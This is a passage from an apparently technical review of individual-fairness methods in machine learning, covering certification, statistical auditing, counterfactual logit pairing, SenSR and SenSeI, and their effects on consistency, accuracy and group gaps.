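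A certificate of this kind covers only one person and everyone similar to them, so the solvers must run again for the next applicant. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes FairProof, which certifies each client separately. It gives the client a cryptographic proof of the model's output and of a lower bound on fairness around that client's own data, without revealing the model. The process uses no test dataset, so a company can't cheat by choosing a favorable one. But clients only receive these proofs once the model is in use, so the proofs can't help a regulator decide whether to allow it.

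### Starting fair and staying fair

A global guarantee would cover every possible applicant in advance. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes earlier work in which a verifier called Fairify examined 25 existing classifiers. It proved 19 of them unfair and reached no answer on the other 6, so it certified none. Zhang and Sun therefore start with a fair network and try to keep it fair throughout training.

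The starting network has random weights close to zero, so its output hardly depends on the input. This makes it nearly useless but easy to verify. Fairify proved the starting networks fair for all six datasets tested, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each.

During training, the program then randomly misreports the sensitive attribute. With $k$ possible values, it keeps the true one with probability $e^{g}/(e^{g}+k-1)$ and otherwise picks another at random. It needs a $g$ for which the updates that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average. In the hiring example, suppose the weight on merit is 2, the weight on $s$ is 0, and an applicant with merit 0.5 has the label "invite". The model gives "invite" a probability of 73%. If the record has $s = 1$, a training step of size 0.01 raises the weight on $s$ by 0.0027. If it has $s = -1$, the weight falls by the same amount. With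 $g = 0$ the two values are equally likely, so the expected change is zero.

The actual change can still differ from the expected one. In a batch of 64 such applicants, the random reports rarely balance, so the weight on $s$ typically moves by about 0.0003. That is enough to break the global guarantee if merit can take any value, because an applicant extremely close to the cut-off will get different answers for different values of $s$. Zhang and Sun accordingly state in their main theorem that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair", and their argument relies on small steps and little variation. But they then treat the trained networks as proven fair without this qualification. They ran the verifier on the starting networks but checked the trained ones only on test inputs, where changing the attribute never changed the answer.

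The table shows accuracy in their experiments, with prediction consistency in brackets.

| Dataset and attribute | Starting network | Ordinary training | Wicker and colleagues | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 75.4% | 83.3% (96.4%) | 83.2% (99.7%) | 83.2% (100%) |
| Bank, age | 71.0% | 89.0% (84.2%) | 87.9% (100%) | 88.5% (100%) |
| German Credit, gender | 75.6% | 75.5% (87.0%) | 70.5% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) |
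| COMPAS, race | 55.6% | 72.5% (90.1%) | 55.4% (100%) | 67.8% (100%) |
| Health, gender | 68.0% | 80.7% (64.1%) | 68.9% (100%) | 80.7% (100%) |
| Law School, gender | 73.7% | 84.4% (25.6%) | 84.0% (90.4%) | 84.4% (100%) |

On COMPAS and Health, the networks trained with Wicker and colleagues' method are hardly more accurate than networks that have learned nothing, so their perfect consistency means little. On German Credit, the same is true of all the methods.

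The 25.6% for ordinary training on Law School also looks wrong. It matches, to the decimal, the share of people for whom Ruoss and colleagues could certify fair treatment by their own ordinary network, and the 64.1% for Health matches their figure for that dataset. Zhang and Sun take the 25.6% to mean that the model treats more than 74% of people unfairly, but people without a certificate may still be treated fairly. If Zhang and Sun reused these numbers, ordinary training is probably much less unfair on both datasets than they report.

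Training took 122 seconds on Adult, 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. The 122 seconds exclude the 38 minutes spent verifying the starting network. Certifying the 6,512 people in the test set with LCIFR would add about half an hour, at 0.29 seconds per person, so the total times are closer than the training times. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters, far more than an exact verifier could handle.

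Their definition of fairness requires only that the decision stay the same when the sensitive attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. A network that never receives the attribute meets this definition without any special training method or verifier, but they didn't include such a network among their baselines. Like the fixed swap lists, the definition doesn't account for features that stand in for the attribute.

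### Other certificates

Some methods accept a small chance of error so that they can handle larger models. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If a large majority of the copies agree, a small change to the input can't alter the result. The program estimates the majority from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) applied this to individual fairness. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended it to images, where nobody can write down a rule for who is similar. The method defines the set of similar people using a generative model, which can produce altered versions of a face.

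Wicker and colleagues look beyond single people and ask how unfair a model could become if the population changed. They let every person in the data move by a limited amount on average, then calculate an upper bound on the average unfairness around the new positions. This leaves out cases that a global guarantee has to cover, such as their example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. They call their criterion distributional individual fairness, as SenSeI does, but in SenSeI moving a person produces the counterpart they are compared with.

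| Method | What the guarantee covers | Kind of guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Individual Fairness Revisited* | a neural network's predictions | statistical | weaker than an exact proof |
| Peychev and colleagues | one image and its altered versions | from smoothing | depends on the generative model |
| CertiFair | every possible input | exact | networks with a few dozen hidden units |
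| Wicker and colleagues | the average over populations close to the data | an upper bound | loose if the box is large |

Verification tools continue to improve. *NNV3* (2026) certified 87% to 89% of the people it tested on Adult when only the sensitive attribute could change, in less than 0.8 seconds each. The share fell as other features were allowed to vary more. Testing with those other changes is harder and more useful, since a program can check a single attribute with few values by trying them all.

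### Testing instead of proving

An auditor who can't get a proof may settle for a statistical test. In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) run a gradient search from each person in a test set and divide the loss at the end by the loss at the start. The auditor concludes that the model is unfair if the average ratio exceeds a tolerance by more than chance would explain. Maity and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 1.25, which they derive from the four-fifths rule that American regulators use to screen hiring practices. Suppose 400 people have an average ratio of 1.40 with a standard deviation of 1. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.32, which is above 1.25, so the auditor would call the model unfair.

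This test accounts for sampling error but not for an incomplete search. A weak search lowers the ratio, so it can hide unfairness but is unlikely to make a fair model look unfair. In Olson and colleagues' experiments, where all the ratios were within 1% of 1, a model would pass the test whether it was fair or the search had failed. A pass therefore means little unless the auditor also shows that the same search can find unfairness in a model known to be unfair.

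### What every certificate takes for granted

None of these methods checks whether the metric is right. LCIFR certifies that a model follows the regulator's rule, but Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a careful regulator may build biases into that rule without noticing. Of the guarantees here, only SenSR's bound includes a term for error in the metric, and the size of that term depends on how far the metric is from the exact one, which nobody knows.

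If the lender from the causal example uses income alone as its score, a verifier can correctly prove that the lender is fair under a metric that ignores only gender and unfair under the causal metric.

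## Does the training carry over beyond a fixed list of swaps?

A certificate covers only the changes that the metric ignores, so it does not cover words or attributes that nobody thought of. Researchers have tested whether training carries over to such cases by keeping some swaps out of training and trying them afterwards. The results also help in choosing a method, because searching for the worst-case comparable input takes more work than picking a random swap from a list, and the extra work is hard to justify if both methods fix the same problems.

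### Random swaps and words off the list

Counterfactual logit pairing, the method of Garg and colleagues, is the natural rival to the search. The training program minimises

$$\sum_{x} \ell(x, y) \;+\; \rho \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big|\,g(x) - g(x')\,\big|$$

where $g(x)$ is the model's raw score for a comment, $x'$ is the comment with a listed word swapped, and $\rho$ is the weight of the penalty. In practice the program draws one random swap per comment each time. Take the model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The raw scores differ by 7.8, so with $\rho = 1$ the pair adds 7.8 to the total, twice the loss of 3.9 for getting the harmless sentence about gay people so wrong. After training with $\rho = 5$, the model gave both sentences 14%.

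Garg and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Blanking replaces every listed word with the same placeholder, so the model can't tell which group a comment mentions. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data, with their original labels.

The researchers trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words and keeping 12 others out of training. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity when they swapped identity words in short non-toxic comments from a different forum.

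| Training | 35 training words | 12 held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blanking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, $\rho = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, $\rho = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

With the largest weight, logit pairing removed nearly 99% of the gap for the words it had trained on and 16% for the held-out words. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalises better than blanking, which is true but a generous reading of the results. The figures are averages over ten runs with no spread given, and a weight of 0.05 did about as well on the held-out words as a weight of 5, so some of these small differences may be chance.

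The effect seems tied to the listed words. After training with $\rho = 5$, the average cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of identity words was 0.87, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training. (A value of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.) The model had learned to treat the listed words almost as one word, and the penalty doesn't move the embeddings of words that aren't on the list.

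For listed words, however, the training carried over to new sentences. On artificial sentences unlike the training data, the gap for non-toxic examples fell from 0.180 to 0.004. The training also carried over to toxic comments when Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to non-toxic ones. They had excluded toxic comments because swapping a word in an insult such as "That's so gay" can legitimately change whether it is toxic, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

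Blanking can widen the gap between a listed word and an unlisted one. "Jewish" was on the list and "Christian" was held out. The ordinary model gave "Some people are Jewish" a 28% probability of being toxic and "Some people are Christian" 4%. After blanking, the figures were 61% and 16%, so the gap grew from 24 points to 45. With logit pairing, they were 13% and 14%. This is only one pair of sentences, but it shows how a method can score perfectly on its own list and still increase unequal treatment.

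### Eleven thousand baby names

Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on a task where no list of swaps could be complete. They returned to their classifier of positive and negative words, which should give every first name the same score. The 94 test names came from earlier research on word embeddings. Forty-nine were typical of white Americans and 45 of African-Americans; 48 were female and 46 male.

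A name's score is the log of the odds that it is positive, and the race gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The ordinary network had a race gap of 7.01, so the odds of "positive" were about 1,100 times higher for a typical white name than for a typical African-American one. To check beyond names, Yurochkin and colleagues compared the scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" and called the difference the cuisine gap.

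The experiment used two metrics. The first ignored 50 directions that the procedure later called FACE picked out from about 11,000 names given to babies in New York City, which included only 32 of the 94 test names. The second ignored every direction spanned by the test names themselves, as if an expert had listed exactly the words that should be treated alike. The table gives averages over ten runs, and accuracy was between 93% and 95% throughout.

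| Training | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| An older method of cleaning the embeddings first | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Search with ordinary distance, no fair metric | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| The 50 directions removed from the data, no search | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, metric from baby names | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, metric from the test names | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

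The result for baby names is the best evidence that SenSR can work beyond a fixed list of swaps. At least 62 of the 94 test names were not used to build the metric, and the race gap still fell almost to zero. The cuisine gap fell too, although neither of the two cuisine sentences contains a name. If one of those sentences had a 50% probability of being positive, a gap of 4.10 would put the other at 98%, while a gap of 0.23 would put it at 56%.

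The metric built from the test names did slightly better on those names, but this is a weak test because the same names were used to build it. On the cuisine sentences it did much worse, with a gap of 1.11, or 75% against 50%. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting". Just as an overfitted model fits its training examples very closely and does worse on new ones, this model becomes very fair towards the items that define the metric and is less fair towards others. They warn practitioners about metrics built from knowledge that is too specific, and call for datasets and procedures that test whether fairness generalises.

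The difference probably arises because the baby names come from many more ethnic backgrounds, so the directions in which they vary include some that also separate "Italian" from "Mexican". The number of ignored directions doesn't explain it, because 94 names can span up to 94 directions and the baby-name metric ignored only 50. If the variety of names is the reason, how well a metric carries over to new swaps depends mainly on how varied its examples are.

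These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the cuisine gap comes from a single pair of sentences. Repeating the training ten times shows how much the result varies between runs, but not whether it holds for other cuisines, such as Ethiopian and French. Second, the gaps are differences in raw scores, so they depend on how extreme a model's scores are overall. If a network halved all its scores, its classifications and accuracy would stay the same, but every gap would be half as large. Training on worst-case inputs probably makes scores less extreme, which could account for much of the improvement from the search with ordinary distance but is unlikely to explain a race gap 23 times smaller.

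### What the search added in that experiment

The middle rows of the table partly separate the effect of the search from that of the metric. The race gap was 1.00 with the fair metric but no search, 3.88 with a search but no fair metric, and 0.30 with SenSR, which has both. The metric therefore contributed more than the search for race. For gender and cuisine, the search with ordinary distance did slightly better than removing the directions.

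If SenSR worked perfectly, the network would ignore all 50 directions and score each word the same with or without them. Ordinary training on data with those directions removed could produce the same network, so SenSR's lead over that method must come from which of the possible networks the training picks. One plausible cause is that SenSR also allows some movement, at a penalty, in directions the metric does count. This would make the scores change less steeply around every training word, which could weaken the effect of gender and racial associations that lie outside the 50 directions.

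Yurochkin and colleagues didn't include random swaps in this experiment. They could have replaced one baby name with another at random and penalised the difference in score, as logit pairing does. With 11,000 names, random swaps might have worked nearly as well as their method.

### Toxic comments with half the list

Yurochkin and Sun compared the search with random swaps, using the same list of 50 identity words as Garg and colleagues. They represented each comment by 768 numbers from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on these numbers. In each of ten runs, they gave the fair methods a random 25 of the 50 words, then tested the networks with all 50.

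The test of prediction consistency is strict, because a comment that contains one of the words must keep its classification when each of the other 49 replaces it. The last column gives the average standard deviation of the predicted probability of toxicity across the 50 versions of a comment.

| Training | Prediction consistency | Spread over ten runs | Variation in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
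| Ordinary | 0.621 | 0.014 | 0.072 |
| SenSR | 0.729 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Logit pairing | 0.763 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| SenSeI | 0.773 | 0.043 | 0.029 |

All three fair methods made classifications much more consistent. The ordinary network classified at least one version of a comment differently in 38% of cases, compared with 23% for SenSeI. But SenSeI did only one percentage point better than random swaps. If the spreads are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so the experiment doesn't show that the search is better. SenSeI was also slightly less accurate than logit pairing. Both methods have an adjustable weight that trades accuracy for consistency, so they may just be at slightly different points on the same trade-off.

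SenSR did about three points worse than random swaps. Yurochkin and Sun take this as evidence that penalising differences in output works better than training on the worst-case loss. That fits with the fact that SenSR misses swaps that change the output without raising the loss.

Ordinary training doesn't use the word list, so its spread of 0.014 comes only from the random split of the data and the training itself. The other spreads are about three times as large, and most of the excess probably comes from which 25 words each run drew. So even with a search, the result depended noticeably on the list.

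Yurochkin and Sun argue that SenSeI could generalise to unseen words because it searches from every comment, while logit pairing can only change comments that contain a listed word. Their test can't confirm this because it uses a single score for the 25 words from training and the 25 new ones. The same result could come from differences on only the new words or only the old ones. Reporting the new words separately, as Garg and colleagues did, would have answered the question with the same ten runs.

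Yurochkin and Sun's experiment with occupations gives a little more evidence that the training carries over. The network uses a short biography to predict which of 28 jobs a person has. They built the training pairs by exchanging pronouns such as "he" and "she", but in the test they also exchanged titles and first names. Consistency rose from 94.2% with ordinary training to 97.4% with logit pairing, 97.6% with SenSR and 97.7% with SenSeI, so the random swaps used in logit pairing achieved nearly all of the gain.

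### Why the search gained so little

In the toxic-comment experiment, Yurochkin and Sun built the metric from the same 25 words that logit pairing used. They swapped these words in the training comments and found the 25 main directions in which the resulting versions differed. They set the movement budget to zero and switched off the second stage of the search, so the search could move only along those 25 directions.

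With a linear model, it is easy to see that this gives the search almost no new information. Suppose the model's score is $w \cdot \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the comment's embedding, and a swap changes the embedding by $\delta$. If logit pairing penalises squared differences, as it did in this experiment, its average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot \delta)^2\big] = w^\top C\, w, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta \delta^\top\big]$$

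The penalty is zero only if the weights $w$ are perpendicular to every change $\delta$ that the swaps cause. SenSeI penalises the model until $w$ is perpendicular to the metric's 25 directions, which are the main directions of essentially the same matrix $C$. With a strong enough penalty, the model therefore stops using the same information whether the program picks the swap at random or searches for the worst one.

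The search can add more when the model is a neural network, because a network can behave well at every listed swap and badly at some point in between. But the search still moves only in directions learned from the list. Suppose swapping in a new word shifts a comment's embedding by 3 units along those directions and by 4 units in a direction that none of the 25 listed words revealed. If the score changes by 0.5 per unit in the new direction, the swap changes the score by 2, even if training has removed all of the model's dependence on the other directions.

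This also explains why random swaps apparently carried over better here than in Garg and colleagues' experiment. Their network learned its own word embeddings, so it could satisfy the penalty by giving the listed words similar embeddings. Yurochkin and Sun kept BERT's embeddings fixed, so the network had to learn to ignore whole directions in them. A new word with a similar meaning probably shifts the embedding in similar directions.

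### Inputs that no one could write

The search in SenSR and SenSeI produces a list of numbers that neither method turns back into text, whereas a swap produces a sentence, though sometimes a silly one.

The sentiment experiment represented each sentence as the average of its word embeddings, so one can estimate how far a search can stray. In a ten-word sentence, replacing one name with another moves the average by a tenth of the distance between the two names. If the search moves the average by the full distance, it has gone ten times as far as any single swap could, and matching that point with real words would mean replacing all ten. In the toxic-comment experiment, movement along the free directions was not penalized, so only the number and size of the steps limited the search.

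It may not matter much for training if the search finds points that match no real sentence. A model that ignores a direction completely also ignores it at the points where real sentences lie. But training on inputs the model will never receive uses extra computation and may reduce accuracy. The problem matters more for an audit. A journalist or a court can understand that a model flags a comment about Muslims but not the same comment about Christians. A point in a space of 768 dimensions would hardly persuade anyone, since the developer could reasonably reply that no user can type it. An auditor could look for the real comments closest to the point and report how the model treats those.

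### Pairs that a language model writes

Another way to go beyond a fixed list of swaps is to generate better texts. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) notes that single swaps often produce unrealistic sentences. Changing one word in "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church" gives a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. Lohia's program therefore changes related words both separately and together, then uses a grammar checker and language models to filter out unrealistic results. It can also change several attributes at once, so "white man" can become "black woman".

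Lohia measures success by the flip rate, which is the share of texts for which at least one altered version gets a different label. The comparison with single swaps is unfair because the method includes all of them, and before filtering, extra versions can only raise the flip rate. One refinement also seems to be a mistake. To produce more flips, the program replaces words that strongly influence the prediction with their opposites, so "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman". The program gives the new sentence the old label for retraining, but a model that judges whether comments are rude should treat the two sentences differently.

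Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, let language models do the rewriting and asked people to check the results. They started from a dataset of about two million online comments and created pairs in three ways:

- They swapped words, using a much longer list than the usual 50.
- They used style transfer. A program removes the words that most clearly show which group a comment mentions, and a language model trained on similar comments fills the gaps for another group.
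- They asked GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, to rewrite comments about one group so that they were about another.

They then trained toxicity classifiers with logit pairing on different sets of pairs and tested each classifier on every set. The table shows how often each classifier gave both members of a pair the same label.

| Training pairs | Tested on the 50-word list | Tested on the longer list | Tested on style transfer |
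|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| 50-word list | 98.3% | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| Longer list | 93.1% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Style transfer | 95.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| All three methods | 95.5% | 97.8% | 94.9% |

Training on the 50 words removed 92% of the unequal answers for those words, but only about 40% for the longer list and for style transfer. Training on style transfer removed roughly 80% in all three cases. The first result is fairness over-fitting again, in a different kind of model and without any search. Training on more varied pairs reduced it considerably. The 40% is much better than the 16% in Garg and colleagues' experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable, since one counts changed labels and the other measures changes in probability, and the longer list may include some of the 50 words. Dorner and colleagues also started from a pretrained language model, which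 probably already represented related words in similar ways.

Crowdworkers mostly agreed that the two comments in a pair should be treated alike. Nine people judged each of 720 pairs, all of which exchanged men and women, Christians and Muslims, or black and white people. A majority considered different treatment unfair for 97.5% of the word swaps, 96.2% of the style-transfer pairs and 93.7% of the GPT-3 pairs. The generated pairs were therefore no more acceptable than simple swaps, and their advantage is that they are more varied.

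Agreement was lower for 500 random pairs from the full collection, with a majority of annotators wanting equal treatment for 78.8% of them. The full collection also includes swaps between different kinds of groups, which probably explains the drop. One pair replaces "boys" with "Hindus" in "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" Annotators often rejected equal treatment for such pairs because the new version can sound mocking.

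On the pairs that people had approved, the classifier trained without pairs gave both members the same label 82.1% of the time. Training with the 50-word list raised this to 92.8%, the longer list to 95.8% and the full collection to 96.5%. The last two figures have overlapping error margins, so most of the gain over the 50-word list on these pairs came from using a longer list. Dorner and colleagues also trained a filter on the human judgments to remove unsuitable pairs. Using the filter raised the figure to 97.4%, again within the margin of error, and the filter caught fewer than a third of the pairs that people had rejected.

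They did not test SenSR or SenSeI. An obvious next step would be to run the search with a metric built from their pairs, because the pairs reveal more directions than a list of 25 words.

### Other languages and photographs

Later results give little reason to expect that training on swaps will carry over automatically. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained Dutch classifiers on swapped sentences, then tested them on short templates such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by the name of a group. They treated groups as equally as a classifier trained without swaps when the words were about age, but less equally in every other category.

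*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared SenSeI with fixed pairs on photographs. An image-editing model made men look like women and women look like men, and human annotators discarded poor edits. This left 230 pairs from CelebA, where the classifier has to recognise blond hair, and 144 from LFW, where it has to recognise a smile. The table shows how often the prediction changed with the person's apparent sex.

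| Training | CelebA | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| Edited photos added to the data | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Penalty on differences between paired photos | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| SenSeI | 8.0% | 16.1% |

Fixed pairs clearly did better than SenSeI, whose improvement on CelebA amounts to about five photos out of 230. But the comparison favoured fixed pairs, because the same image editor produced the training and test pairs, so the pairing method was trained on almost exactly the changes it was tested on. The researchers took SenSeI's metrics from the original SenSeI code. They could have built its metric from the edited photos, as Yurochkin and Sun built theirs from swapped words, and so tested the effect of the search alone. The result does show that a search is of little use if its metric doesn't capture the changes that matter.

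Jung, Yu and colleagues also tested hair length, which the training pairs did not vary. They lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photos, which shouldn't affect whether it is blond. The ordinary classifier changed its prediction for 15.3% of the photos and the classifier trained on pairs for 20.4%, so training it to ignore sex had made it more sensitive to hair length. This is probably because both features help predict hair colour in these photos, and when the penalty stops the classifier from using one, it relies more on the other. Vargo and colleagues had seen something similar on census data, where removing gender and race made models less consistent about marital status. Jung, Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a classifier to imitate an ordinary one's average output on both photos of a pair, which lowered the share of changed predictions to 10.9%.

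### Separating the search from the metric

None of these experiments varies only the search. In the sentiment experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues compared SenSR with removing the directions from the data, but not with moving the data randomly along those directions. In the toxic-comment experiment, the methods differed both in how they picked a counterpart and in whether the counterpart was a real text.

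A better experiment would use one list of training words, one metric built from it and five ways of training:

| Training | Where the counterpart comes from | How the program picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | no counterpart; the free directions are gone from the data | – |
| Random swap | the list | at random |
| Worst swap | the list | the swap that changes the output most |
| Random point | the free directions | at random, as far away as the search usually goes |
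| Full search | the free directions | the point that changes the output most |

The program would use the same penalty on differences in output wherever there is a counterpart. Researchers would test all five models at equal accuracy on real texts, using only words that played no part in training or in the metric. If the full search beats the random point, looking for the worst case helps. If the random point beats the random swap, the benefit comes from moving through the embedding space, and the search adds nothing. If the worst swap does as well as the full search, trying all 25 listed words would be enough, and every counterpart would be a readable sentence.

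The researchers should then repeat the comparison with metrics built from broader material, such as thousands of names or Dorner and colleagues' generated pairs. The results so far suggest that broader metrics would change the scores for new words more than the choice of search does. With the same search, the baby-name metric left a cuisine gap about a fifth as large as the narrower metric did. In the toxic-comment experiment, SenSeI's search gained one percentage point over logit pairing when both used the same words.

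## What does it cost in accuracy, and does it narrow gaps between groups?

A model can be perfectly consistent and still useless, for example if it gives everyone the same answer, so anyone choosing a training method needs to know how much it reduces accuracy. Consistency also doesn't determine the size of the gaps between groups. The SenSR and SenSeI papers report consistency, accuracy and group gaps on the Adult data, where the model predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.

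### Seven ways to train an income model

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on data about 45,222 people. About 25% of them earn at least $50,000, so a model that predicts everyone earns less than that is right about 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it classifies every low earner correctly and every high earner incorrectly.

Spouse consistency is how often the model gives the same answer for two copies of a person, one listed as a husband and the other as a wife. Nothing else differs between the copies, so some of the wives have "male" in the gender column. Gender and race consistency is how often the model gives the same answer for all four copies of a person, which cover every combination of man or woman and white or non-white.

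Their group measure compares true positive rates within each income class:

$$\text{RMS gap} = \sqrt{\frac{g_{\text{high}}^2 + g_{\text{low}}^2}{2}}$$

$g_{\text{high}}$ is the difference between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women whom the model classifies correctly, and $g_{\text{low}}$ is the same difference for low earners. The ordinary network had an RMS gender gap of 0.179. The larger of its two gaps was 0.216, so the other must have been about 0.13.

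The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues added the rows for EXPLORE, and Yurochkin and Sun added the row for SenSeI. Adversarial debiasing is a group method that trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the model's output, and trains the model to make that prediction difficult.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | RMS gender gap | RMS race gap |
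|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Sensitive directions removed, no search | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.00 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, gender kept | 79.4% | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, gender left out | 78.9% | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| SenSeI, $\rho = 40$ | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
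| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 | 0.070 |

SenSR lowered balanced accuracy by four percentage points and plain accuracy by 2.6, from 81.3% to 78.7%. Together, these figures imply that the share of high earners the network recognised fell from about 86% to 79%, while the share for low earners fell only from about 80% to 78.5%. Being a husband probably helps a model recognise high earners in these data, and SenSR discourages the network from using that information.

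Little of SenSR's improvement in fairness can come from making the network respond less to everything. Replacing about 12% of the ordinary network's answers with coin flips would lower its balanced accuracy to SenSR's 78.9%. It would also shrink every gap by 12%, but that would leave an RMS gender gap of 0.157, compared with 0.068 for SenSR.

### Why deleting the directions isn't enough

Removing the sensitive directions from the data barely reduced accuracy and, as in Vargo and colleagues' experiment, guaranteed perfect consistency for gender and race. But spouse consistency rose by only two points, and the gender gap shrank by only a fifth. The direction that best predicts gender mixes many features, so removing it still leaves a difference between a husband and a wife that the network can use.

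SenSR's metric ignores the same directions, but SenSR did much better on both measures. As in the baby-name experiment, the small moves its search makes in other directions may explain the difference.

Yurochkin and colleagues see the spouse result as evidence that fairness carries over, because the metric doesn't use the husband and wife features directly. But the test is modest. Their regression for predicting gender used all the other features, including these two, so the metric probably already leaves out part of the difference between husband and wife.

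The choice of metric mattered about as much as the choice of method. SenSR with EXPLORE's metric, and with gender kept as an input, beat SenSeI on every measure except the gender gap. However, EXPLORE learned that metric from the income labels, and none of these experiments combined it with SenSeI. Leaving gender out of the classifier's inputs made its predictions slightly more consistent when gender and race changed, but less consistent for spouses. Mukherjee and colleagues still recommend leaving gender out, because using it to predict income can easily introduce bias.

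SenSeI had the smallest gender gap and the lowest accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun report only one value of $\rho$ for this dataset, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a milder penalty would have saved. Like Mukherjee and colleagues, they copied the results for the older methods instead of running them again, so small differences between the papers, such as 79.4% against 78.9%, may be due to chance.

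### Fairness at no measurable cost

Yurochkin and Sun got a very different result on the occupation task, which uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of 400,000 short biographies. The test swaps the pronouns, titles and first names in the biographies.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Consistency | RMS gender gap | Mean gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.942 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Logit pairing | 84.1% | 0.974 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
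| SenSR | 84.2% | 0.976 | 0.087 | 0.054 |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 0.977 | 0.086 | 0.054 |

The last two columns summarise the gaps in true positive rate across the 28 occupations. The RMS gives more weight to large gaps than the mean does. For example, gaps of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.08 and an RMS of 0.12. The figures for ordinary training are similar, so a few occupations probably account for much of the unfairness.

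SenSeI's accuracy gain of a tenth of a point is well within the variation between runs. Yurochkin and Sun call this a mild improvement, but it is safer to conclude only that accuracy did not fall as raising $\rho$ made the model more consistent. On toxic comments, however, the same methods lowered accuracy by one to two points.

About 70% of the RMS gender gap remained. The swaps change how a biography refers to its subject, but they don't remove the other differences in what men and women in the same occupation write. If a female surgeon describes more teaching and fewer operations than her male colleagues, the model may still be less likely to classify her as a surgeon.

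### When a cue helps and when it misleads

Ignoring a sensitive attribute lowers accuracy only if the attribute would change the best prediction for comparable people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are comparable, and 70% of the men and 60% of the women earn over the threshold. The best prediction is "high" for everyone, so a model that ignores gender loses no accuracy. If only 40% of the women earn that much, the best prediction for women is "low", and ignoring gender lowers accuracy from 65% to 55%.

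In Adult, men are far more likely than women to be high earners, and the dataset contains few facts about each person, so gender and marriage provide information that the other columns don't fully replace. A biography usually gives a lot of detail about a person's work, so the pronoun adds little. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can even help, because the model no longer relies on a spurious link between gender and occupation.

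However, the test biographies came from the same collection as the training ones, so the link between gender and occupation holds in both. A larger gain would need a population in which that link has changed. The next table returns to the case where 40% of the women were high earners during training and shows what happens if that share later rises to 60%.

| Women who are high earners | Accuracy using gender | Accuracy ignoring gender |
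|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in training | 65% | 55% |
| 60%, after the change | 55% | 65% |

Both rows use the same models. A test would show a ten-point loss in accuracy on old data and a ten-point gain on new data.

### Accuracy against biased labels

Biased labels can reverse the result in the same way. The biased recruiter from the earlier example invited 60 of 80 men and 5 of 20 equally qualified women. An ordinary model that has to answer yes or no invites all the men and rejects all the women, which matches 75% of the recruiter's decisions. A fair model invites everyone and matches 65%.

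A recruiter without prejudice would have invited 60 of the men and 15 of the women. Measured against those decisions, the ordinary model is right about 60 men and 5 women, or 65%, while the fair model is right about 60 men and 15 women, or 75%. The fair model is therefore ten points more accurate, but nobody could have seen this from the actual recruiter's records, against which it scored ten points lower.

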